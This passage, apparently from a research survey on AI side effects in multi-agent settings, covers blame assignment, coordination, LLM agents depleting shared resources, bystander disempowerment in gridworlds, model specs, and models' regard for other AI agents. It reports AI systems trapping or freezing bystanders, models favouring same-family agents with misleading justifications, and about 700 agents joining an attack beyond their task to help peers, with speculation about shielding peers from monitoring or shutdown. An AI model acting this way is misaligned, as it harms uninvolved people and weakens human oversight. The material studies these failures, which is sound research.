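where $Q_1$ is the return from its own task. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a slack of 10, a robot may take any action within 1 point of the best. If the shortest corridor is worth 50 points, it may use one worth 49.5 but not one worth 48. In the pond example, a robot whose slack doesn't cover the 2 points has to keep pouring, whatever happens to the fish. Saisubramanian and colleagues had warned that this ordering, which they first used for single agents, does not suit safety-critical harms.

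The method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans for its own task as if it were alone.
2. A central monitor, which has a model of the side effects, calculates the joint penalty for these plans.
3. An algorithm called RECON divides this penalty into *blame* for each robot.
4. Each robot plans again, with its blame as a second objective.

To find a robot's blame, RECON considers states that differ only in things the robot can change and that matter for the side effect. In the warehouse, it imagines the robot with a smaller shelf, not in a different place. With $R_N^{*}$ for the largest possible joint penalty and $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant, the blame $B_i$ of robot $i$ is

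$$B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s),\qquad b_i(s)=\tfrac12\Big(R_N^{*}+\epsilon+R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\Big)$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that robot $i$ could have brought about. A robot that could have reduced the penalty more receives more blame.

When all three robots pour at the pond, RECON gives the same result as the Shapley value. None of them could have reduced the penalty alone, so all have the same $b_i$ and each is assigned 4 points. They are assigned points only because $b_i$ includes the constant $R_N^{*}$, which is the same for every robot, whether or not it poured. If there were a fourth robot that poured nothing, RECON would assign all four 3 points each, while the Shapley value would assign the fourth robot none. If only two of the three robots pour, RECON assigns those two 4.8 points each and the third 2.4.

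The advantage of RECON is speed, because it considers each agent's alternatives separately. Computing an exact Shapley value requires considering every group of agents, and 100 agents can form about $10^{30}$ groups.

#### Results

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings: the warehouse, a kitchen where food has to stay away from garbage bins, and a seabed where robots carrying chemical samples can damage coral. RECON reduced side effects more than the other methods they tried, even though only half the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took an average of 4 minutes for the seabed, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen.

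The blame initially covers only the robots' first plans, so new plans can cause side effects that nobody has been charged for. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore trained a model to predict blame in other situations. They tried this version on two real robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable:

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| Each robot considers only its task | 40.33% |
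| Penalty for individual effect | 38.86% |
| Considerate reward, adapted | 46.83% |
| RECON with predicted blame | 10.33% |

The poor result for the considerate reward is weak evidence about the original method, because the adapted version replaced other people's value functions with the part of the joint penalty left after subtracting a robot's own blame.

The simulations also left out the hardest case, in which another robot adds no further harm, like the third robot at the pond. Their penalties grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so removing one robot always reduced the penalty at least a little. With a penalty of $\ln(N+1)$ for $N$ robots, for example, the first robot adds 0.69 and the eleventh adds 0.09.

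### Choosing actions together

Agents that can coordinate do not need to divide the blame. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, had neighbouring agents choose their actions jointly. The designer specifies which small groups can cause side effects together, and the joint penalty is the sum over these groups:

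$$R_N(s,a)=\sum_{l}R_l(s_l,a_l)$$

Here $s_l$ and $a_l$ are the states and actions of group $l$. Each agent first rules out actions that would interfere too much with its own task. The agents then exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the best expected result for all the groups. At the pond, the robots would compare all eight combinations of pouring and not pouring and find that the fish survive if at most one robot pours.

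Choudhury and colleagues tested this on robots that push boxes in adjacent rooms, where some floors are noisy if neighbours push at the same time. With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects. Robots that instead split each group's penalty equally and learned separately removed about 50% and lost more task performance.

The best result was a 90% reduction with seven robots, but they gave up an average of 36% of the task performance they were allowed to lose, compared with 3% to 7% in the tests with four to six robots. The seven robots also worked on larger grids, so the number of robots may not explain the difference.

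The robots learned which combinations were harmful from simulated human feedback, which Choudhury and colleagues assumed contained no mistakes. A real person would have to judge what several robots did at the same time, which is harder than judging one robot.

### Tracing responsibility in a network

Blame is harder to assign when nobody can observe the whole system. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, proposed a framework that records agents' actions, estimates which events influenced which, and watches for a rise in violations of rules set by the designer. Responsibility for an event $e$ depends on the chains of influence that lead to it:

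$$\rho_i(e)=\frac{\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_i(e)}\beta^{|p|}}{\sum_j\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_j(e)}\beta^{|p|}}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_i(e)$ contains the chains that start with an action by agent $i$, $|p|$ is the length of a chain, and $\beta$ is 0.8. If one agent influenced the event through one step and another through three, they bear 61% and 39% of the responsibility.

After an alarm, a supervisor penalises the responsible agents for $H$ steps. Alqithami derived a limit on the long-run share of steps with a violation:

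$$\eta^{*}=\frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H-g_{\max}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $g_{\max}$ is the most that hostile agents can expect to gain. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, $H$ is 25, $g_{\max}$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 1, at most 6.25% of steps involve a violation. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, the penalties still exceed the gain, but the limit is 100% and guarantees nothing.

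The framework reduced violations in 96% of 324 simulated combinations of settings, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The median reduction was 11.9%, and the agents' total reward hardly changed. In one task, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and requests above a certain size were violations. With 50 agents, the framework lowered the share of requests that were violations from 75.4% to 62.6%. With 500 agents, the reduction was only 1.5% to 4.1%.

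These results do not support using penalties, although the limit is about them. When Alqithami tested the parts separately, penalties alone left the violation rate at 75.4%. The improvement came from *patches* that directly altered the behaviour of the agents found responsible. A simple cap on requests, which needed no tracing, eliminated violations and gave the agents a higher total reward than the full framework.

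Another approach is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes each agent responsible for particular tasks and for coordinating the work they involve. This helped agents detect harmful actions and recover from failures, and kept communication closer to proportional to the number of agents.

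### Agents with different owners

All these methods need an authority that can change the agents' rewards or plans. If the three robots belong to different companies, no company can penalise the others, and each still saves 2 points by pouring. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* for the point that conflict, collusion or poor coordination can cause failures that tests of single agents may miss.

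*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that many AI assistants use on behalf of different people. An assistant that sends more requests serves its user better, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everyone. Programs collecting training data for language models have already caused a similar problem, sending so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went offline.

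Willis and colleagues asked three language models to write strategies for games of this kind, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group. In one game, each player can keep 1 point or contribute it to a fund that doubles it and shares it equally. Everyone gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But each point contributed returns only 0.5 points to the contributor in a group of four, and 0.03 in a group of 64.

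They then simulated 512 users who copied the choices of more successful ones. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total reward was low. The simulated users could see how well others were doing but could not negotiate or recognise one another, so the result is better evidence about the incentives than about how real users would behave.

#### Draining a shared reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied agents that depend on the resource they deplete. Four copies of a language model each managed one household's electricity and could draw on a shared reserve. The copies could not communicate. The researchers told each copy to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply.

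The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. With a level of $S$, a capacity of $K$ and a refill rate of $r$, it gains

$$r\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

per round. In the scarcest condition, $r$ was 0.611 and $K$ started at 60 kilowatt-hours, so a half-full reserve gained 9.2 per round and a reserve of 10 gained only 5.1. The households would together need 11 per round if they made no effort to save energy. They could keep the reserve going by switching off some appliances or contributing surplus energy from the day.

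When the refill could cover demand, the agents preserved the reserve. In the scarcest condition, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and more than 90% of the resulting shortfall came in the second half. Allowing more reasoning clearly helped only one of the three models tested.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone does not explain the language models' behavior. The models acted more like households that gave the future too little weight, but the experiment could not show whether the models planned badly, misunderstood the refill rule or failed to coordinate.

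#### Letting agents make the rules

Similar failures had appeared in an earlier simulation, GovSim (2024). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models tested in GovSim sustained a shared resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences. Under the rules that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, agents harvest from a pool of up to 100 units, and whatever remains doubles before the next round. Five agents can take 10 units each indefinitely, but if each tries to take 12, they empty the pool in the third round.

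In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 fish per round to survive. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving.

| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
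| Eventually too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the scarce fishery, the sustainable catch fell to 28 fish per round, but five agents needed 35. The agents often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. When the group started with 100 fish in a common treasury, its success rate rose to 27.5%, and all five members survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs. Extended reasoning led to the same success rate, but every successful group had removed at least one member.

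### Influence lost in small steps

People's influence can also disappear through many small changes. Suppose a port has 100 jobs, each with a different company, and workers can close the port by striking as long as people hold at least 30 of the jobs. If 80 companies replace their workers with AI systems, the remaining 20 workers can no longer close the port by striking. Reversing any one company's decision would leave people with 21 jobs, still too few, so no company would be responsible under a test of individual effect.

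*Gradual disempowerment* is the idea that people could lose control over society in this way, without any AI system trying to take it from them. One objection is that people can still vote and own property when nobody needs their work. The reply is that governments and companies respond to people partly because they depend on people's labour, so votes and property might protect people less once that dependence ends.

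### Quotas, prices and rules of conduct

A *quota* limits the total directly. If a regulator allows 5 litres per day and issues permits for 3 litres at a time, only one robot can pour each day and the fish survive. Quotas work well when the threshold is known and someone can enforce the limit, as with the cap in Alqithami's simulations. But the permits must go to owners rather than agents, or a company could get more permits by running more robots. A quota also doesn't increase the supply. Sharing Rehm's scarce catch equally would give each agent 5.6 fish when it needs 7.

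A *price* lets the agents that benefit most continue. Suppose pouring saves the three robots 1, 2 and 5 points instead of 2 each. At a charge of 1 point per litre, each robot would pay 3 points to pour its water, so only the third pours. However, the regulator has to know roughly how much the robots save. If all three save 5 points, they all pour and the fish die. If all three save 2, none of them pours, although one could have done so safely. Prices are therefore safer when damage rises gradually than when it begins at a threshold.

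A *rule of conduct*, such as acting only in ways that would be harmless if everyone did the same, needs no permits or payments. GovSim included a hint of this kind, which told each agent what would happen to the resource if everyone took as much as that agent was about to take. At the pond, each robot would calculate that three robots pouring 3 litres each would pour 9 litres in total, and would carry its water to the tank instead. The rule is stricter than necessary, since one robot could pour safely. It also requires each robot to know how many others there are.

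Rules of conduct also depend on owners being willing to follow them. A company that ignores the rule saves 2 points per robot, and the users in Willis and colleagues' simulation copied whoever did best. Willis and colleagues had their models write each strategy as code before playing, which would let a developer test the strategy and reject it before release if it were harmful. That check could help enforce a rule, but only if all developers of competing agents apply it.

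## Assistants that help one person at a bystander's expense, 2025 to 2026

A single assistant can harm others by serving one person well and ignoring everyone else. Suppose a household robot works for Ana, who shares a flat with Ben. The robot clears the hallway for Ana by stacking boxes outside Ben's door. This lets Ana go wherever she likes but traps Ben, the *bystander*, in his room.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues measure the harm to a bystander as a loss of empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. They call this loss *bystander disempowerment*.

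### A loss compared with a reference policy

Let $\mathcal{E}_B(s)$ be the bystander's empowerment in state $s$. If the assistant follows the policy $\pi_A$, the bystander's total empowerment over time, with later steps discounted, is $J_B(\pi_A)$. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between this total and the total under a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J_B(\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}_B(s_t)\right],\qquad D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

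The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero.

Yang and colleagues proved that this happens when an assistant makes certain trade-offs often enough. A *trade-off action* raises the user's future empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be the discounted number of extra trade-off actions that the assistant takes compared with the reference policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. Then

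$$D_B\ge\eta\,\delta_B-\epsilon$$

For example, suppose the robot blocks Ben's door four more times than the reference policy would, and each block reduces his future empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, for a total loss of at least 2 bits. If the robot's other behaviour gives him back at most 1.2 bits, he is at least 0.8 bits worse off overall. If it could give him back 3 bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee that he is worse off.

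The proof is mostly bookkeeping. A designer would struggle to use it for prediction, because finding $\epsilon$ in advance is about as hard as measuring the whole loss. It does show why a designer can't judge the risk from the surroundings alone. Any robot in a hallway full of boxes could block Ben's door, but the harm depends on how often a particular robot does.

### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, to find out how often assistants disempower bystanders. Each world contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. A program generates random layouts on a five-by-five grid and places boxes next to the user, so the assistant has a reason to move them. The user and the bystander each follow the shortest path to their own goal.

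The researchers trained each assistant on one of two objectives. *Empowerment maximisation* rewards the assistant for the user's empowerment, whatever the user's goal. *Goal inference* rewards it for helping the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective includes the bystander. The researchers tested assistants at four levels of capability, with 100 layouts per level. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

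| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time, without a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. The layouts were the same for both, so the difference came from what the assistants did. More capable assistants were not always worse for bystanders. With empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant had no body and could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to harm the bystander by accident.

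#### Four ways to disempower a bystander

The researchers then looked at the layouts with the most disempowerment at each level of capability and found a different mechanism in each:

- *Occupying the bystander's goal*: An assistant that could only push boxes pushed some towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. The bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened with empowerment maximisation but not with goal inference.
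- *Building a bottleneck*: An assistant that could also pull boxes moved them from the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap, then stood in it until the user came that way. Results varied widely between training runs, so assistants did not always learn to do this.
- *Leaving the bystander trapped*: The bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Goal inference led to greater disempowerment here than empowerment maximisation, which gives some value to every place the user might go.
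- *Freezing the bystander*: The most capable assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user.

The last mechanism probably explains the 96% rate. A moving bystander may get in the user's way. If an assistant is rewarded when the user reaches a goal, freezing the bystander removes this interference without reducing the assistant's reward. An assistant that maximises empowerment instead estimates what the user could do if the bystander moved at random. This estimate already allows for the bystander's movements, so the assistant has less to gain by stopping them. Yang and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis.

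Inferring the user's goal is often the more natural choice for an assistant, since most users want help with something specific. But an assistant that better understands what its user wants can also more clearly identify other people as obstacles to it.

#### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\;\big(J_U(\pi_A)+J_B(\pi_A)\big)$$

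where $J_U$ is the user's total. In the hallway, suppose the robot can stack the boxes outside Ben's door, which leaves Ana 16 places to go and Ben 1, or along the walls, which leaves Ana 8 and Ben 4. The first arrangement gives Ana 4 bits and Ben none, and the second gives them 3 and 2. A robot that counts only Ana's empowerment blocks the door. One that counts both uses the walls, because 5 bits is more than 4.

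Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 new layouts where people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher share than in the random layouts, so the rates depend heavily on the choice of layouts. In those 106 layouts, an assistant that counted both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of cases and made no significant difference to it in the other 48%. Bystanders reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs significantly less often.

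Weighting both people's empowerment equally also doesn't guarantee that the bystander keeps any options. If blocking Ben's door gave Ana 64 places to go, she would have 6 bits of empowerment, and the robot would trap him again. The designer could give Ben's empowerment more weight, but Yang and colleagues note that no weighting is objectively correct. The assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic when there are many of them.

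#### How far the rates apply elsewhere

The reference policy in these experiments is an assistant that acts at random, so some failures to help count as disempowerment. Suppose a random assistant happens to free the trapped bystander in half of its runs, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment instead of none. The bystander then averages 1 bit under the reference policy, and an assistant that never moves the box has disempowered them by 1 bit. If the reference were an assistant that does nothing, the loss would be zero.

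Comparisons between levels of capability are also harder to make, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. This may explain part of the small fall from 31% to 27%, although a difference of that size could also be chance. It also makes the 96% more striking, because that assistant did worse than one that freezes people at random.

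The researchers measured empowerment only by where a person could end up in three steps. That covers much of a small grid, but in a building the measure would miss an exit blocked farther away. It would also miss harm that leaves people free to move, such as using up their food.

The rates are evidence that an assistant can learn to obstruct or immobilise someone whom its objective never mentions. They are poor estimates of how often a real assistant would harm a flatmate, because the grids are so small that people constantly get in each other's way, and the simulated bystanders never adapt to the assistant.

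### Developers' rules for language models

Language models that act for their users also affect bystanders, such as the people whose emails the models read or whose files they move. Developers have published documents on how their models should behave in such cases.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Two of the values extend to people other than the user, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes them. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances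 of those affected.

However, bystanders can't give the model orders. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ranks instructions by authority. *Root* rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that the context can override. Instructions in other material, such as an email that the model reads for the user, have no authority by default. If Ben writes to Ana asking that nobody share his address, the assistant doesn't have to obey him as it would obey her. His protection depends on OpenAI's rules, which at root level mostly forbid contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm and breaking the law.

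The 2026 update kept this hierarchy, but Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that it moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to free up space on a drive she shares with colleagues and tells it not to worry about side effects. She has waived a protection that mattered mainly to her colleagues, who had no say, though other rules may still protect them. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

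Other parts of the update are stricter. At root level, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, a model that wrongly concluded it was in a test could ignore harm to real people. The model also should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. This addresses the danger Turner described, in which an agent avoids a penalty by getting others to do the damage.

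Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action, according to Mowshowitz. In the constitution, Anthropic also says it wants Claude to "maintain the core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans" when dealing with other AI systems.

#### Tests of whether models comply

Published rules protect bystanders only if models follow them. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

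OpenAI had tested its models against an earlier version of the Model Spec in March. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations, each written to test a particular clause. GPT-5 Thinking, itself one of the tested models, graded every response five times from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was at least 6. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, scored 87%.

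These scores are weak evidence of how models treat bystanders. The test covers only text conversations, while the greatest risk to bystanders comes from models that can send messages, delete files or make purchases. OpenAI tests such behaviour internally. The overall score also gives every prompt the same weight, so whether a model writes one haiku instead of three counts as much as whether it harms somebody. *The Helpful Agent Problem* comes closer to measuring harm to bystanders, because it counts the favours that harm an absent team.

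Outside researchers have also tested whether models follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audits 16 models from six developers. One model generates prompts for each statement in a developer's rules, the model being tested answers them, and a judge model rates the answers. In the main measure, the same developer's model both answers and judges, so the result shows whether the model at least behaves consistently with its own reading of the rules. A model could be consistent and still overlook third parties. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* concludes that some evidence of compliance exists but has significant gaps.

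### How language models treat other AI agents

Assistants increasingly share their environments with other AI agents. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether language models show consideration for one another. They define *welfare regard* as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm a possible subject of welfare, for that subject's own sake. The study doesn't try to settle the dispute over whether AI systems have any welfare.

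The researchers tested Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings. In each, one model could help another or protect it from harm. The four main settings were:

| Role of the tested model | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Its subagent receives hostile comments on its code | Claude comforted the subagent most often and Grok almost never. No model reported the reviewer in more than 10% of trials. |
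| Coworker | Its jobs fill a shared computing queue, so another agent can't work | Grok gave up places most often. |
| Peer | Another agent is struggling with a proof | Kimi offered the most comfort. Gemini offered practical help in 29% of sessions, more than any other model. |
| Researcher | A user asks it to build an experiment that might harm a model's welfare | Claude raised the most concerns and added the most safeguards. Gemini did almost nothing. |

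Averaged over all seven settings, Claude showed apparent welfare regard 38% of the time and the other models 27% to 32%. Results differed greatly between settings, and Grok came second to last overall but first in two of them. Claude was more likely to offer comfort than resources, while the reverse was true of GPT. Cassel and colleagues worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, so it would be useful for researchers elsewhere to repeat the comparison.

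Whether Claude helped others depended on what it had to give up and on the role it was assigned. In one setting, it reviewed conversations between agents and could step in when one agent abused another, but stepping in left other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three conversations would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose. Claude nearly always shared capacity when its instructions made it responsible for allocating it among all the agents, but almost never when they made it responsible only for its own service. A sentence in the instructions may therefore be enough for a designer to change how an assistant treats others, or for a user to make it selfish.

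#### Favouring the same family

Claude showed regard for other Claude models 48% of the time and for models from other developers 36% of the time. To find out why, the researchers changed the model names that Claude saw. In a test about sharing resources, Claude shared with GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but with Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. Only the label, not the actual model, had a significant effect. Claude rarely admitted to favoring models labeled as Claude. It usually justified sharing with a supposed Claude model as efficient, and refusing a supposed outsider as staying focused on its task.

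Such favouritism could harm people. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender's AI agent that negotiates loans with customers' agents. If it gives better terms to Claude agents than to GPT agents, customers who chose GPT get worse loans. Gemini also favoured models from its own family, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated models from other developers.

#### Helpful behaviour and its motives

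The study measures behaviour, and Cassel and colleagues caution that it does not establish why the models behaved as they did. A model that comforts a distressed agent may be imitating human manners or avoiding anything that resembles distress. One that shares computing time may assume everyone is working towards the same goal. Even a model that explains its concern may not be describing what drove its choice. The effects of labels and role descriptions suggest that any regard for others is not deeply ingrained.

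An agent's motive for sharing helps predict what it will do in new situations. An agent that shares because it assumes a common goal may stop when goals conflict. One that cares about other agents may protect them when it shouldn't, for example by shielding them from monitoring or shutdown.

Cooperation between agents has already harmed outsiders. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, roughly 700 agents joined an attack outside their assigned task. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers", and some risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. It is unclear whether they did this out of regard for the other agents or because they treated the whole group as themselves.

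## Weighing many people against each other, 2022 to 2026

An assistant that takes bystanders into account has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Any penalty that covers several people implies some weighting, even if the designer never thought about it. Adding up everyone's losses, for example, treats a loss of 5 points to one person as being as bad as a loss of 1 point to each of five people.

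Suppose Ana and Ben share their flat with Carla, who uses a wheelchair, and their robot has time for one job. It can turn a spare room into a workspace, which would mostly help Ana, or build a ramp to the front door. The ramp would help Carla a great deal and Ben a little, because he has a bicycle, but it would take up some of Ana's storage space. The table shows how well each of them would fare, in points.

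| | Robot does nothing | Workspace | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Sum** | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| **Sum with Carla counted twice** | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| **Lowest score** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Anyone worse off than now?** | | No | Ana |

The workspace has the higher sum. The ramp comes out ahead if Carla's score is counted twice, and it also wins under the worst-off rule, which compares only the lowest scores. A rule against making anyone worse off forbids the ramp, because Ana would lose a point.

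This last rule has the advantage of comparing people only with their own starting points, not with each other. But it lets a one-point loss for Ana block a gain of three points for Carla, or even three hundred. When a plan affects thousands of people, somebody nearly always loses something, so the rule may leave inaction as the only option. It also protects the starting point, however unequal.

### Whose points are worth what

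If the robot had recorded Carla's points on a scale twice as large, she would have 2 with the workspace and 8 with the ramp. The sums would be 17 and 19, and the robot would build the ramp. Doubling someone's scale has the same effect on a sum as doubling their weight, so a caring coefficient has no definite meaning until the designer fixes the scale. The worst-off rule also depends on the scale. If Carla's points were ten times as large, the lowest score would be Ben's 6 with the workspace and Ana's 5 with the ramp, and the robot would choose the workspace under that rule.

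Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, explain why watching people is not enough to compare how strongly they want things. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best for them, so their behaviour fits both sets of rewards equally well. A robot may learn that Carla wants the ramp more than a new lamp, but not whether she wants it more than Ana wants the workspace.

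#### Normalisation

A common remedy is to *normalise* each person's points so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. In the flat, the workspace then scores 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0 for Carla, and the ramp scores 0, 1 and 1, so the two plans tie with a total of 2 each.

Normalisation assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Ben's range of one point now counts as much as Ana's range of four. A person choosing between two lamp colours would likewise count as much as a person who might lose their home.

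The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the robot could throw away Ana's belongings, which would leave her with 0 points and change nothing for the others. This widens Ana's range from 4 points to 9, so the ramp now scores 5/9 for her instead of 0. The ramp then beats the workspace by 2.56 to 2. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, construct a similar case and warn that it allows manipulation. Someone could change the ranking of two plans by misreporting how they feel about a third.

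#### Voting

Voting rules avoid the problem of scale because they use only the order in which people rank the options. Under the *Borda count*, each person gives 2 points to their favourite of three options, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and tied options share their points. The workspace gets 4 points, the ramp 3.5 and doing nothing 1.5. The workspace would still win if the ramp were worth a hundred times as much to Carla, because rankings don't record how strongly people feel. Adding an irrelevant option can still change the result. If throwing away Ana's belongings is also on the ballot, the workspace and the ramp tie at 6.5.

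An agent has too many possible policies to rank one by one. Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy by how often it leads to each action in each state, which makes it a point in a geometric shape containing all possible policies. A policy's rank for each person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less. This lets them adapt several fairness rules from voting theory. Under one rule, 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of the alternatives to it. An algorithm can efficiently find policies that satisfy this rule, but some of the voting rules, including the Borda count, are computationally hard.

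### Between the sum and the worst-off

Hall and colleagues set out a theorem that narrows the choice. It has three main requirements:

- If everyone is better off under one option than another, the rule prefers that option.
- The ranking of two options depends only on how people evaluate those two.
- Very small errors in people's scores do not overturn the ranking.

If there are at least three options, any complete and consistent ranking that meets these requirements amounts to a single continuous function of everyone's scores, so designers only have to choose that function. The theorem also excludes some popular measures of inequality. If two people bear burdens of 1 and 2 under one plan and 3 and 3 under another, the second plan scores better on the Gini index because it is more equal, although both people are worse off.

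One family of functions runs from the average to the worst-off rule. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposal for AI systems that serve people with different values, give it as

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

where $V_i$ is the score of person $i$, which has to be positive, and $\alpha$ is the aversion to inequality. At 0 this is the average, which always agrees with the sum. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches the worst-off rule. In the flat, the ramp wins once $\alpha$ is above about 0.26.

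At $\alpha=1$, the formula becomes the geometric mean, also known as *Nash welfare*. The workspace scores the cube root of 9 × 6 × 1, or 3.78, and the ramp scores the cube root of 5 × 6 × 4, or 4.93. Doubling Carla's points multiplies both results by the same number, so the ramp still wins, and people's scores do not need a common unit. But adding 10 to each of her scores would make the workspace win, because 9 × 6 × 11 is more than 5 × 6 × 14, so the zero on each person's scale must be meaningful.

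#### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that both each person's and society's preferences between uncertain prospects follow the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and because nobody's utility has a natural unit, choosing them still requires comparing one person's utility with another's.

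Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 that a sum doesn't reflect whether each person had a fair chance. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only free room, and whoever gets the room gets 9 points and the other gets 1. The sum is 10 whether the robot gives the room to Ana or tosses a coin, but only the coin toss gives Ben a chance.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) distinguishes two ways to combine welfare with chance. If the robot applies the worst-off rule to each outcome and then averages, the coin toss scores 1, the same as giving Ana the room. If it averages each person's points before applying the rule, the coin toss scores 5. The paper recommends the first method when a single run matters most, and the second when the agent runs its policy many times and the rewards add up. If Ana and Ben toss a coin for the room every week, they will each average about 5 points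 a week, whereas a single toss leaves one of them with 1.

### Assistants with several principals

An assistant's *principals* are the people it serves. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns what several principals want and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each principal then has a reason to mislead the robot. This is hard to prevent because, by Gibbard's theorem, any procedure with three or more possible outcomes and no use of chance either lets one person decide everything or sometimes rewards people for acting strategically.

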